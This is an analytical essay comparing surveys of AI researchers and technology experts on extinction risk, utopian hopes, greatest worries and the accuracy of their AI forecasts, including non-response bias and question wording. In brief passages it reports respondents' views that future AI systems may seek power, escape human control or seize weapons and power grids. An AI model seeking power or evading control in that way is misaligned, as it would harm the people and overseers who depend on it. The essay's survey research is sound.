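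Even a much weaker effect would matter, because a probability can be wrong by a far larger factor than most guesses. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that common sense limits guesses about the population of Tanzania, while a probability of extinction could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. In October 2025 AI Impacts knew of only one study that had found the drop of six orders of magnitude, and that study tested the public. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random, so it could easily give some researchers the version with odds and examples. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that many researchers who wrote 5% would have been equally comfortable with 1 in 1,000.

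### The 85% who did not reply

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took the survey, so the opinion of the whole field depends far more on the views of non-respondents than on those of respondents.

Grace and colleagues looked up public details of a random sample of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66%. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these traits had no clear link with opinions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but women expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America. More replies from Asia would therefore probably have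 made the results more worrying.

AI Impacts also checked whether people already preoccupied with AI risk had produced the result. It looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. (One table in the paper has 71% of this second group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, so at least one of the two is probably wrong.)

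People who opened the survey and then left may also have biased the results. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. AI Impacts says these people could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

These checks make a large bias less likely, but none of them measures what non-respondents think. The possible effect is easy to calculate. Of those who replied, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If *q* is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among all the researchers is:

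0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × *q* = 5.7% + 0.85*q*

If no non-respondents would have given 10% or more, the true share is about 6%. If all of them would have, it is about 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but a moderate difference also matters. If 28% of non-respondents would have given 10% or more, compared with 38% of respondents, the true share is 29.5%.

Readers may find it easier to judge how much more willing worried researchers would have to be to take part. In the table, "worried" researchers are those who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Every row is consistent with the actual results, in which 15% of the researchers invited responded and 38% of those respondents were worried.

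| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others | Response rate of worried researchers | Response rate of others | True share who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds as likely | 12% | 18% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| 5.5 times as likely | 57% | 10% | 10% |

Non-response probably can't account for all the worry in the survey results. If only 10% of researchers were worried, more than half of them would have had to reply, compared with one in ten of the rest, to produce those results. The invitation didn't mention risk, which makes such a large gap less likely.

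The median of 5% is more sensitive to who replied. Of those who did, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of the field, and the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts calls it highly implausible that researchers strongly motivated by existential risk produced the headline figure, and that is probably right. But a mild difference in willingness to reply across the whole sample would be enough to raise the median to 5%, and AI Impacts found larger differences for women and people in industry.

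Of the 12 people who used the 2024 survey's link to explain why they declined, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Their concerns included that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to show whether those who declined would have answered the survey differently. AI Impacts suggests a better test: pay some researchers much more than $50 and see whether the extra people this recruits give different answers.

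### Leading questions and the sponsor

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to those that told respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly.

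Dietterich is right that answers based on an assumption can mislead readers who overlook it. But the assumption doesn't explain the high numbers, because the direct questions about extinction don't include it and their mean answers were higher.

Dietterich's complaint about the survey's focus is harder to answer. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned even as an example, and that the direct extinction questions come near the end. This order reduces any influence of the extinction questions on earlier answers. But the survey has no matching direct questions about utopia, which supports his complaint.

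The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. A more specific question might not produce lower answers, though. Of the three versions of the question, the one that names a cause, loss of control, had the highest mean answer.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences from which AI Impacts recruits respondents. It does not invite researchers who publish at the main AI ethics conferences, so its results are a poor guide to the views of a group that often rejects the survey's whole framing. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email. They did reply more often, but this seems to have had little effect on the results. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely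 bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with over 10,000 citations. The figure was lower, at 48%, for those with 20 or more years in their field.

Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement see AI as a leading threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 it also tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though it admits the trial was informal. Outsiders can also check the results because the questions and data are published. The funders' outlook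 is more likely to have influenced which questions AI Impacts asks than how people answer them.

### Whether researchers should be forecasting at all

O’Donovan and colleagues at University College London raise a more basic objection, arguing that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They cite work in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed.

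The criticism that these surveys treat AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future is partly unfair. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. They also publish the spread of answers, which is very wide. But the criticism does apply to the headlines, which usually reduce thousands of conflicting answers to one number.

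AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can show this is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate or rush a technology depends on a guess about its harms and benefits. The first reason is strong, since it needs only evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously. The second justifies asking for guesses, but doesn't make them accurate enough to compare a 5% risk with a 2% one.

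AI Impacts criticises the London survey in return and puts that survey's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%. Both figures are shares of the 99,516 people who were sent the survey, but the lower one counts the 4,260 responses in the final dataset and the higher one counts all 7,595 surveys started. AI Impacts' own 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the fairest London figure to compare with it lies somewhere between the two. The London team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to reply.

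### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can score a 5% estimate of extinction, because a person who said 5% and a person who said 0.001% both expected humanity to survive. The surveys also include forecasts of AI progress, which can be scored because they have dates.

AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. In 2023 respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They placed the other six later, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Grace and colleagues say that respondents expected this about 20 years after AI could write a best-selling novel, and their chart appears to put the 50% date slightly after 2047.

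In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, so people may argue about whether the agents had human help. Either way, the result came some two decades before the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of achieving it. Such a forecast leaves room for an earlier arrival, so one surprise doesn't prove it unreasonable. But it was already inconsistent with the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because solving a famous problem is one task, and AI should be able to do it no later than it can do every task.

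Respondents' forecasts for ordinary programming were more accurate. They gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) describes one engineer supervising an AI that translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. That is a much larger job, so AI probably reached the website milestone a little early.

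Researchers have sometimes forecast dates that were too early, at least by their own later judgement. Later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 survey. The mathematics forecast is therefore a poor reason to make every other date in the survey twenty years earlier.

Researchers have misjudged how fast AI would progress, and it would be surprising if their estimates of extinction risk were more accurate. AI's capabilities are their own subject, and they had a record of past progress to guide them. The risk of extinction also depends on how governments, companies and the AI systems themselves behave, and researchers have less expertise in most of that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an established theory from which to calculate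 such a risk.

Someone who underestimated AI's ability in mathematics may also have underestimated how dangerous it could become, but they may have underestimated how much it could help with safety research or defence too. It is therefore unclear whether their estimate of the risk was too low or too high. The case that it was too low would be clearer if rapid progress itself added to the danger.

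Researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and they might also underestimate how much AI could accelerate its own development. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within thirty years. If researchers underestimate that acceleration, people would have less time to correct mistakes, and the risk estimates might be too low. That is a reason to re-examine the estimates, but the error in the mathematics forecast doesn't show how much to change them.

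Skill at predicting technology may not carry over to predicting its consequences. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, written by the organisers of a different survey, reviews that survey's forecasts for 2025. The combined forecast, made only a year ahead, was about right on AI test scores but too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

AI Impacts has asked a few questions about specific future years that are more closely related to risk. In 2023, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, that they would "take actions to attain power". Once those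 years arrive, checking these answers will test researchers' judgement about danger better than checking any forecast about mathematics.

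## Surveys asking researchers what worries them and what they hope for

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities. They instead asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which researchers can answer even if they refuse to estimate the chance of human extinction. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

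In the headline of an article about this result, Responsible AI UK asked whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answered, "Our survey suggests not". In the AI Impacts survey eight months earlier, half the respondents gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a chance of at least 5%. The same person could easily give both answers, even though they look contradictory.

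### How the London survey worked

The London team had no list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before (or without) formal publication. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. After removing unfinished responses and those from people who had not consented, they had 4,260. They published their analysis in March 2026, about 20 months after the survey closed.

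Posting a paper on arXiv is much easier than publishing at the conferences AI Impacts uses. The London sample therefore includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who build it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was only in English.

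Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and put each answer in up to three of them. The published percentages add up to about 137%, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4 categories.

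The table shows the four largest categories and some smaller ones that bear on the extinction and utopian narratives.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
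| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
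| Nothing | 1.4% | No worries about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | AI development stalling |

No single worry dominates, and existential risk ranks sixteenth. Some respondents explicitly rejected the extinction narrative. One, whose answer the team classified as malicious use, was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about what people do with far less intelligent systems. Another complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". By contrast, one respondent wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction".

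About as many people worried that AI progress would stall as worried about disempowerment. Fear of a stall is the item in the table closest to the utopian narrative, since it makes most sense for someone who expects a lot from further progress.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction and a 90% chance that AI-generated misinformation seriously damages elections within a few years. She could then answer "5%" in the AI Impacts survey and "fake news" in the London survey, and both answers would accurately reflect her views.

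If every AI researcher were like her, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and the London share for existential risk would be zero. If instead 3.4% of researchers thought extinction almost certain and the rest thought it impossible, the London share would be 3.4% and the AI Impacts median would be zero. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the London figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a typical probability.

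A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths. If she ranked her worries by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, extinction would almost certainly come first, so she must be ranking them in some other way.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about harms that are likely, close, or already happening, as most people do. Or she may not believe her 5%. Someone who made up the number to answer a questionnaire has little reason to worry about it. If most researchers are like that, the median of 5% overstates how seriously they take the danger. The London survey can't settle this, because the team didn't ask for probabilities as well as worries.

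AI Impacts asked the same sample both kinds of question, and its respondents also ranked misinformation above a powerful AI with badly set goals. This suggests that the surveys' results differ mostly because of the questions rather than the people asked. The London result is therefore not evidence that researchers became less worried between October 2023 and the summer of 2024.

A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also found that experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they rate it. In the study, 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Who answered may explain some of that gap, since experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern but rated severity only for risks in their own area.

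The experts in that study were as divided as the London respondents. Their most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three for only 26.8%. Power centralization followed at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%, with dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality both at 21.6%. These percentages are higher than the London ones partly because each expert chose three risks. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk.

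### Adding the related worries

The London team's category for existential risk (3.4%) is narrow, and people with similar fears could be counted under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the four categories cover at most 10.4%. The share could be lower because the team could put one answer in several categories, and it would be only 4.0% if every answer in the other three were also under alignment and control.

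The true figure is probably close to the top of that range. Four other categories (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and the team reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Overlap therefore reduced the total by only about two percentage points. If the categories about advanced AI overlap to a similar degree, together they cover between 9% and 10% of answers, about as many as malicious use.

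But this does not mean that one researcher in ten worries most about extinction. The team's example for alignment and control is about making "increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI that may not share people's interests, which could describe a machine taking over the world or a hospital using bad software. The example for advanced AI is only a statement that AGI is the most interesting topic. The disempowerment category includes loss of meaning, which is closer to the fear of becoming redundant than to the permanent loss of control that "disempowerment" means in discussions of existential catastrophe.

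Some respondents in the larger categories may also have had extinction in mind. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, notes in the Responsible AI UK article that few respondents who worried about misuse gave specific cases. Someone who wrote "bad actors" may have been thinking of phone scams or an engineered pandemic. So the share of respondents whose greatest worry is existential is at least 3.4%, and could plausibly be two or three times that.

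The team's main finding holds even under the most generous count, which combines all the worries about advanced AI. Those total about 10%, while the four categories about how people use AI total 25%. Hype and public misunderstanding total as much as 10.5%, so roughly as many researchers may worry most about people misjudging or overselling AI as about advanced AI itself.

In an article more careful than its headline, Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about alignment and control. Karanam also reports that the 3% was about the same in universities and in industry, and takes this as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. That may be right, but the London team has run the survey only once, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

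### Asking whether a catastrophe is plausible

Surveys can also ask researchers whether they agree that a catastrophe is plausible, instead of asking for a probability or a ranking. This produces much larger numbers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. Of those surveyed, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

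The imaginary researcher with a 5% estimate might well be among them, since many people would call a 5% chance plausible. A journalist could then report her three answers as "36% fear AI catastrophe", "researchers put extinction at 5%" and "only 3% worry about existential risk".

Agreement depends on how respondents interpret "plausible" and on the comparison to "all-out nuclear war." Some objected that the comparison was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. The 36% who agreed therefore leave out people who expect serious harm from AI but nothing so extreme. They also include people who expect humanity to survive, because a nuclear war could kill billions without killing everyone.

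The 36% figure is lower than one would expect, given that 48% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey of the same year gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is a lower bar than extinction, and something with a 10% chance is surely plausible in the ordinary sense of the word. Language researchers may have been less worried than the wider group, or the limit of "this century" may have led some to disagree. People may also be more willing to write 10% in a box than to agree, in words, that AI could be as catastrophic as a nuclear war.

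Far more respondents (73%) agreed that automation of labour by AI could plausibly lead to revolutionary change this century, on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. At least 37% of respondents must have accepted this without agreeing that a catastrophe was plausible. This doesn't mean they accepted the utopian narrative, because the statement didn't specify whether the change would be good. The Industrial Revolution eventually made people much richer, but it also brought child labour and filthy cities. Both the extinction and utopian narratives depend on AI being enormously powerful, which most of the language researchers surveyed found plausible before ChatGPT existed.

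The survey was a "metasurvey", in which respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On artificial general intelligence (AGI), the split they predicted was close to the actual one. Language researchers on both sides knew that their field disagreed about AGI.

### AGI and "normal technology"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the list of worries that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a term from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and not as a potential superintelligence. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the London respondents' views on AGI, meaning AI that matches human intelligence. 51% agreed that it is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral.

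The team's conclusion could still be right about today's AI. A researcher may think AGI is inevitable but a century away, and worry about misinformation in the meantime. The statement about AGI included no date, and the team deliberately left AGI undefined, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of a very capable assistant and others of a machine that outthinks everyone.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). The difference on hype makes sense, since people who expect AGI have less reason to think that companies are exaggerating.

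The believers, who were more afraid of advanced AI, were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps both attitudes come from thinking that AI will be powerful. However, believers were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%), which has no obvious connection with AGI, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the kind of AI they work on.

The London paper also describes a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, part of a study the association published in 2025. Of those members, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a view about method, though commentators could easily read it as a rejection of both narratives. Someone may think that AGI is inevitable but will need new ideas, so the 76% and the London survey's 51% could be compatible.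 AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, and some of the members may now think differently about scaling.

The association's members also had to choose between two aims for the field, and 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% gave priority to pursuing AGI directly. The choice is a little artificial, because most companies pursuing AGI would say they are doing both. Still, the answers show that few researchers consider AGI so beneficial that reaching it should come before everything else, as a committed believer in the utopian narrative might.

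### What researchers hope for

The London team asked about hopes in less depth than about worries. Respondents ticked possible benefits on a list taken from a 2023 survey of the British public by the UK's Office for National Statistics, but were not asked to describe in their own words the best thing AI could do. Researchers were enthusiastic about improvements in education and work. When asked how governments should change their funding for AI, they clearly preferred healthcare and education to the military.

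These are ordinary hopes, closer to better schools than to the end of scarcity. But respondents chose from a fixed list and couldn't describe a future it left out. The survey therefore gives very little evidence of how many researchers accept or reject the utopian narrative.

Using questions from the official survey did allow the team to compare researchers with the public.

| View | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
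|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks or equal them | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The researchers were less enthusiastic than the 87% suggests. Only 54% thought the benefits were greater than the risks, and about a third thought they were equal. The gap between the columns is still large, and nationality probably doesn't explain it, because the team found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

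Researchers and the public differed much less about harms. Both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Their top choices differed only in fourth place, where the public chose worse customer service and researchers chose less social contact. People outside the field expect less good to come of AI, but their gloomier view doesn't seem to come from fearing different harms.

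The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found a similar gap in optimism in its 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. The experts lived in the United States and had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were considerably more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, the economy and education. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

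Loakman and Lin criticise Pew's survey for focusing on the United States and for drawing its public respondents from a standing panel of survey-takers, which they say biased it. Their own sample has bigger problems. In 2025 they recruited 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit, and SurveySwap, a website where people answer each other's surveys. They also encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Most respondents were European.

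Of the practitioners in this group, 46% considered AI's present effect on society negative, and 51% expected a negative effect in future. A year earlier, only 9% of the London respondents had thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The difference is poor evidence that researchers lost their optimism between 2024 and 2025, because this group consisted of 76 people who volunteered through personal networks. The two surveys also asked different questions. A researcher might expect AI to damage politics and still think that its medical uses make it worthwhile.

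### High risks and high benefits

Experts are not always more optimistic than the public on every question. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a German study, compares 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the public. Participants rated 71 projections of what AI might do by how likely each was within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Negative numbers in the table are average ratings below the middle of the scale.

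| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2% | 12.7% |
| Risk | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Benefit | 15.3% | −5.2% |
| Overall value | −4.0% | −19.7% |

As in the other surveys, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. But on average they rated the projections slightly negatively, even though they considered them useful. An academic may expect AI to be able to do something useful and still wish that it would not happen. These averages depend heavily on which 71 projections the survey included, and a list with more cures and fewer surveillance systems would have received more positive ratings.

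The relation between risk and benefit probably depends less on the list. Among the public, people who saw more risk generally saw much less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation. Among the experts, the correlation was only −0.30. The public's general attitude to AI, favourable or unfavourable, seems to shape both ratings, while experts more often judge risk and benefit separately.

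Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found the same thing by another method in a larger survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, then grouped people statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21.2% of the public did. Another 20.6% of the scientists were positive and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 4.4% and 25.3% of the public. Most of the remaining scientists had no clear pattern.

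Many AI Impacts respondents gave some probability to both extinction and utopia. Ambivalence about AI's social effects is much milder, since the risks could be job losses and the benefits better diagnoses. Still, three teams using different questions and samples all found many researchers who combine hope and fear. Dividing the field into optimists and "doomers" misses this large group, because a single scale from positive to negative would put most of them near the middle, alongside people with no strong views.

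### Whether to slow down

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 American adults about whether AI could come to have subjective experience, meaning feelings and perceptions of its own (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They did not ask about extinction, but they did ask whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

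These researchers gave a median probability of 25% that such systems would exist by 2034 and 70% that they would by 2100. Yet only 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build them, and 66% disagreed with a government ban. Most (68%) wanted developers to begin putting safeguards in place now, though the survey statement did not specify what the safeguards should protect against. They split almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The public was more cautious on each of these points, and 66% wanted immediate regulation.

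Researchers are similarly divided over how fast AI in general should be developed. Tech Brew reported that about four in ten of the London respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress.

The surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish a trend. In the London survey, someone happy with the current pace could disagree with "as quickly as possible" without wanting AI to slow down. The AI Impacts question asks what would make people hopeful, which is not quite the same as what they would vote for. A researcher might be more hopeful if AI progress slowed worldwide but still oppose slowing it in her own country, for fear that others would carry on.

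In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, but it already had by 2023, when over a third of published researchers preferred a slower pace. Support for slowing down may well have grown since, but part of the difference could come from the new survey's mention of frontier AI. Researchers can support halting the largest systems, which a few companies build, without expecting their own work to slow down.

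## Written canvasses of technology experts since 2018

Elon University, in North Carolina, asks technology experts to write essays about the future of digital life. It has run these canvasses since 2004, with the Pew Research Center as a partner until 2023, and several since 2018 have been about AI.

In 2018, 63% of respondents expected AI to leave most people better off by 2030. In early 2025, only 16% expected its effect on being human to be mostly for the better. Elon University changes the questions from round to round, which probably explains much of this drop in optimism. The canvasses are more useful for showing how respondents reason than for measuring how many agree.

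### Who writes the essays

Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) describes a procedure that has changed little since. The organisers email people from earlier rounds, including some who made predictions about the internet in the early 1990s, and new people chosen for the topic. Anyone invited may share the link. Respondents answer one or more multiple-choice questions and then write as much as they like. The organisers sort the answers by theme and publish them, naming the writers who agree to be named. About half of the 2018 respondents stayed anonymous.

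That year the organisers invited more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public", and 985 answered at least one question. Of the 519 who described their work, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists, 13% futurists or consultants, and only 8% technology developers or administrators. Many of the named respondents had made their careers in internet governance, media or privacy. They know a lot about how technology affects societies, but most are not AI researchers like those surveyed by AI Impacts.

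Non-response bias can enter twice, because people first decide whether to reply and then whether to write. In the 2026 round, Elon University invited more than 4,000 people, of whom 386 answered at least one question and about 250 wrote at least a sentence or two. Someone who thinks AI will be mildly useful has little reason to write an essay about it. Pew warned in 2018 that the results apply only to the people who took part.

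### The 2018 canvass

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports the answers of 979 people. Respondents had to choose which was more likely by 2030: that AI would enhance human capacities and leave most people better off, or that it would reduce "human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. Sixty-three percent chose the first option and 37% chose the second. Another 25 people chose neither and seem to be excluded from the percentages.

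"Not better off" includes staying the same. One anonymous professor quoted in Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) chose that answer because AI would have "minimal impact" on most people. But Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, counted the whole 37% as worried and called the respondents "AI experts". Axios' *The AI crossroads* presented the canvass as part of a contest between dystopia and utopia, though the question mentioned neither.

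The 63% is just as easy to misread, because a person can believe AI may eventually cause human extinction and still expect a good 2030. The futurist Frank Feather thought AI's effects should all be positive by then if people took care, but that humans might become irrelevant or extinct later in the century. The computer scientist Michael Dyer expected general AI to threaten humanity's existence, but not before 2050.

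Respondents also chose only which of two outcomes was more likely, so their choices didn't reflect how large they thought the harm or benefit could be. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, for example, put the chance that AI would leave everyone worse off below 50%, but thought the possible harm so large that AI might still be bad on balance.

The written answers are more informative. The hopes were mostly practical, such as better diagnosis, help for older people living at home, and teaching suited to each pupil. Anderson and colleagues list the five concerns that came up most often:

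1. People losing control over their own lives
2. Surveillance, and data systems built for profit or power
3. Job losses that widen inequality
4. The decay of skills as people come to depend on machines
5. Cybercrime, autonomous weapons and weaponised information

Extinction is not on the list, though the report notes that "a few" respondents worried about the destruction of humanity, without giving a count. At least six of the published comments raise the possibility, including one from the psychologist Robert Epstein, who thought AIs might gain control of weapons and power grids by 2030 and then help, ignore or destroy humanity as they chose. Even several times that number would be a small share of the 979 respondents.

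Fully utopian visions also seem to have been rare, and they were usually conditional. An anonymous software architect thought AI could lead to a world without scarcity if society could handle the falling demand for labour. Jerry Michalski, who studies the economics of trust and relationships, thought AI could produce utopias in a fairer world, but saw businesses and weak safety nets working against this. Many of the pessimists likewise accepted that AI would create wealth but doubted that its owners would share it.

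Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to accepting both narratives. He wrote that AI could virtually eliminate global poverty and could also create more horrifying weapons, so the right question was "What will we choose to do?" Others rejected both because they doubted the technology. The physicist Robert Logan argued that computers would never equal human intelligence, which would rule out both a machine takeover and a machine-made paradise.

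### The later rounds

*2026 U.S. Survey* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the Elon University group that now runs the series, lists past studies including rounds on ethical AI design in 2021 and on human agency in February 2023. Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023) followed in June 2023. Experts in that round had deep concerns about well-being and high hopes for health care, science and education. The table compares the 2018 canvass with the three most recent AI rounds.

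| Fieldwork | Respondents | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2018 | 979 | Will AI leave most people better off by 2030? | 63% yes, 37% no |
| October–November 2023 | 328 | Will AI's effect on each of 25 areas of life be more positive or negative by 2040? | Most expected harm in six areas and benefit in six |
| December 2024–February 2025 | Over 300 | How will AI change "the essence of being human" by 2035? | 16% mostly for the better, 23% mostly for the worse, 50% equally both |
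| December 2025–February 2026 | 386 | How satisfied will most people be with AI's influence over their lives? | 31% more satisfied than not, 32% more dissatisfied, 33% equally both |

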